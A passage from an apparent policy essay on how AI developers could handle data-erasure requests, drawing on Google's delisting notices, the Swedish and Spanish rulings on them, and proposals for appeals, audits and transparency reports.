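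The person should be able to reply to the refusal without filing a new request, and someone other than the first reviewer should read the reply. The developer should accept several kinds of proof, since a person who lacks one document may well have another. The EDPB recommends involving legal or compliance staff in refusals, which makes sense for the councillor's request but would be excessive when the only problem is a mismatched email address.

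After a successful check, the developer can simply delete its copy of the identity document, but after a failed one the second reviewer may still need it. The developer could keep the copy for a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, and then delete it whether or not the person has appealed.

Developers also need to be able to reverse mistaken removals. A developer can switch off a filter, restore an account during the waiting period or return a page to the corpus for the next training run. This requires a record of what it changed and why, with as little personal data as possible. The developer should also recheck removals when circumstances change, for example if it suppressed a private person's old conviction and that person later runs for mayor.

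Discovering that a request was wrongly granted is the harder problem, because a successful fraudster keeps quiet, while someone whose request is refused has good reason to complain. The publisher of the suppressed information is one of the few people with both the knowledge and the motive to object.

### Should publishers know about removals?

Google used to notify website owners when it delisted one of their pages. The notice gave the page's address but not the requester's name. From September 2015, Google also invited owners to send information that might justify reconsidering the decision. Google told Spain's Audiencia Nacional that it had sent 42,808 of these notices and knew of no owner who had used one maliciously, according to the court's 2019 judgment, *SAN 1801/2019*.

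Leaving out the name gave people little protection. If a page mentions only one person, its owner knows who asked. If it mentions several, the owner can search for each name and see which search no longer finds the page. Erdos (2017), in *Communicating responsibilities*, reports that some owners had republished delisted pages at new addresses, published lists of them or written news stories about the delisting.

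In March 2020, Sweden's privacy authority, IMY, decided that Google's notices telling site owners about delistings were unlawful. IMY's *Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection imposes administrative fine on Google* (2020) explains that a site owner could defeat a delisting by moving the page. IMY also objected to Google's request form because it could deter people from making requests by warning them that the owner would be told. It ordered Google to stop sending the notices and fined it 75 million kronor, or about €7 million, for the notices and for failing to remove two results properly.

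Google argued that the notices let site owners challenge a delisting and helped to detect fraudulent requests. As Edvardsen recounts, the Stockholm court rejected this argument because Google sent the notices only after removing the result, so they couldn't serve that purpose. The court also held that once Google has granted a request, the requester's interest in effective protection generally outweighs Google's interest in telling the site owner. The notices may have affected 5,690 people.

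The court upheld the 50 million kronor fine for the notices and cut the rest from 25 million to 2 million. An appeal court later set the total at 50 million kronor, according to Lexology's *Swedish court upholds Google fine*. In December 2022, Sweden's Supreme Administrative Court refused to hear a further appeal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *IMY investigation of Google LLC concerning data processing*.

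The court's weakest argument is about timing, because a notice sent after a removal can still help to reverse a fraud that it came too late to prevent. Press Gazette could get its articles back in Google's results after false copyright claims only because it knew they were missing. The court's argument about the harm to people with valid requests is stronger. Most requesters are presumably honest, and a notice about every delisting exposes all of them to catch a few frauds.

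In a similar case in Spain, the Audiencia Nacional took a different view and in April 2019 annulled a €150,000 fine that the Spanish data protection authority had imposed on Google in 2016. Much of the court's reasoning was procedural, since the authority had used a penalty against one company to set a general rule and had barely discussed the complaints that started the case. But the court also had serious doubts about Article 17(2) of the GDPR, which requires a controller that has made data public to take reasonable steps to tell others using the data that the person wants links and copies erased.

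The court noted that a notice can sometimes help the requester. For example, a victim of domestic violence might find that a website has published a judgment that names her. She would probably want Google to hide the page and the website to remove her name.

The Spanish court said that it was the EDPB's job to interpret Article 17(2). Eight months later, the EDPB said in draft guidelines that the provision is meant to make original publishers inform others, and doesn't require search engines to inform the publishers of delisted pages. The EDPB also repeated an earlier view that routine notices to site owners have no legal basis. In its June 2026 factsheet, which is milder, the EDPB says that search engines generally don't need to contact the site.

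DIGITALEUROPE, a technology industry group, objected to the draft. Its *Response to draft EDPB Guidelines on the right to be forgotten* (2020) argued that another EU law, on how platforms treat businesses, requires a search engine to let a business inspect the complaint that got its site delisted. It asked the EDPB to accept that a notice can sometimes be lawful.

Erdos thinks the Spanish authority was right about routine notices but too quick to dismiss publishers' interests, which rest on their own freedom of expression. As a compromise, he proposes that in difficult cases a search engine could contact the publisher before deciding, once both have signed a contract that forbids the publisher to reveal who made the request. This would answer the Stockholm court's objection about timing. It might not work with newspapers, though, since an editor could reasonably refuse to give up a story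 about a politician trying to hide a scandal.

An AI developer could use a version of this. If a chatbot has made something up, there is no publisher to contact. If the dispute is about a real article, the developer could ask the requester for permission to contact the newspaper and make clear that refusing won't count against them. Claire Martin would probably agree, because she wants the newspaper to correct its mistake. Someone with a forged letter would probably refuse, but so would many honest people who are afraid of more publicity, so the developer shouldn't treat a refusal as evidence of fraud.

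Telling ChatGPT's users about a removal raises a similar difficulty. If ChatGPT answered a question about a dentist's career by saying that it had removed something at her request, that would encourage people to look for it elsewhere. If it says nothing, they may think an incomplete answer is complete. A general statement in the help pages that ChatGPT leaves out some information for privacy reasons doesn't expose anyone, but it doesn't help people discover a particular mistake.

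The GDPR rules out publishing the requests themselves. In a later case, the Spanish authority, the AEPD, fined Google €10 million for sending the Lumen archive people's names, email addresses, reasons for their requests and the web addresses they complained about (AEPD, 2022). The AEPD said this frustrated the purpose of the right to erasure, since the information ended up in another public database. An independent auditor could do some of what Lumen's researchers do by examining a random sample of removals in confidence.

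### What developers could publish

Totals can reveal a good deal about a developer's screening without identifying anyone. A useful report, unlike OpenAI's, would count requests about accounts, training data and chatbot answers separately, and give the following for each:

- how many requests the developer granted, and how many it refused because of identity, standing, the public interest or abuse
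- how many people it asked for an identity document, and how many of them never replied
- how many refusals it overturned after a second review
- how many removals it reversed, and how many of those involved proven fraud
- how many requests it answered within a month, and the median time for urgent ones
- how many full names it currently blocks.

A refusal rate leaves out people who never replied, so the number of those people matters most for honest requesters. The EDPB found that some organisations already track the share of requests they answer on time and report it to their managers, so part of this work is routine.

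Small numbers in a report can identify people. If a report said that one Luxembourg politician had asked in June to hide a bribery claim, local journalists might guess who it was. Replacing the number with "fewer than ten" doesn't always hide it. If the total is 40 and the other categories add up to 38, the hidden number must be two. The developer should also round the totals, use broad categories and avoid breaking the figures down by both country and month.

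Even good totals can't show how many of the people refused were honest or how many frauds got through. A developer could estimate both by testing its own checks. The EDPB lists sending staff fake requests, to check that they follow the procedure, among the good practices it found. A developer could recruit volunteers to make genuine requests, and have other people try to impersonate them with their consent. If 10 out of 200 honest volunteers failed, the true failure rate would probably be between 3 and 9 percent. The volunteers would need to include people who have changed their names, lost access to an old inbox or have no passport, or the test would underestimate how often honest people fail.
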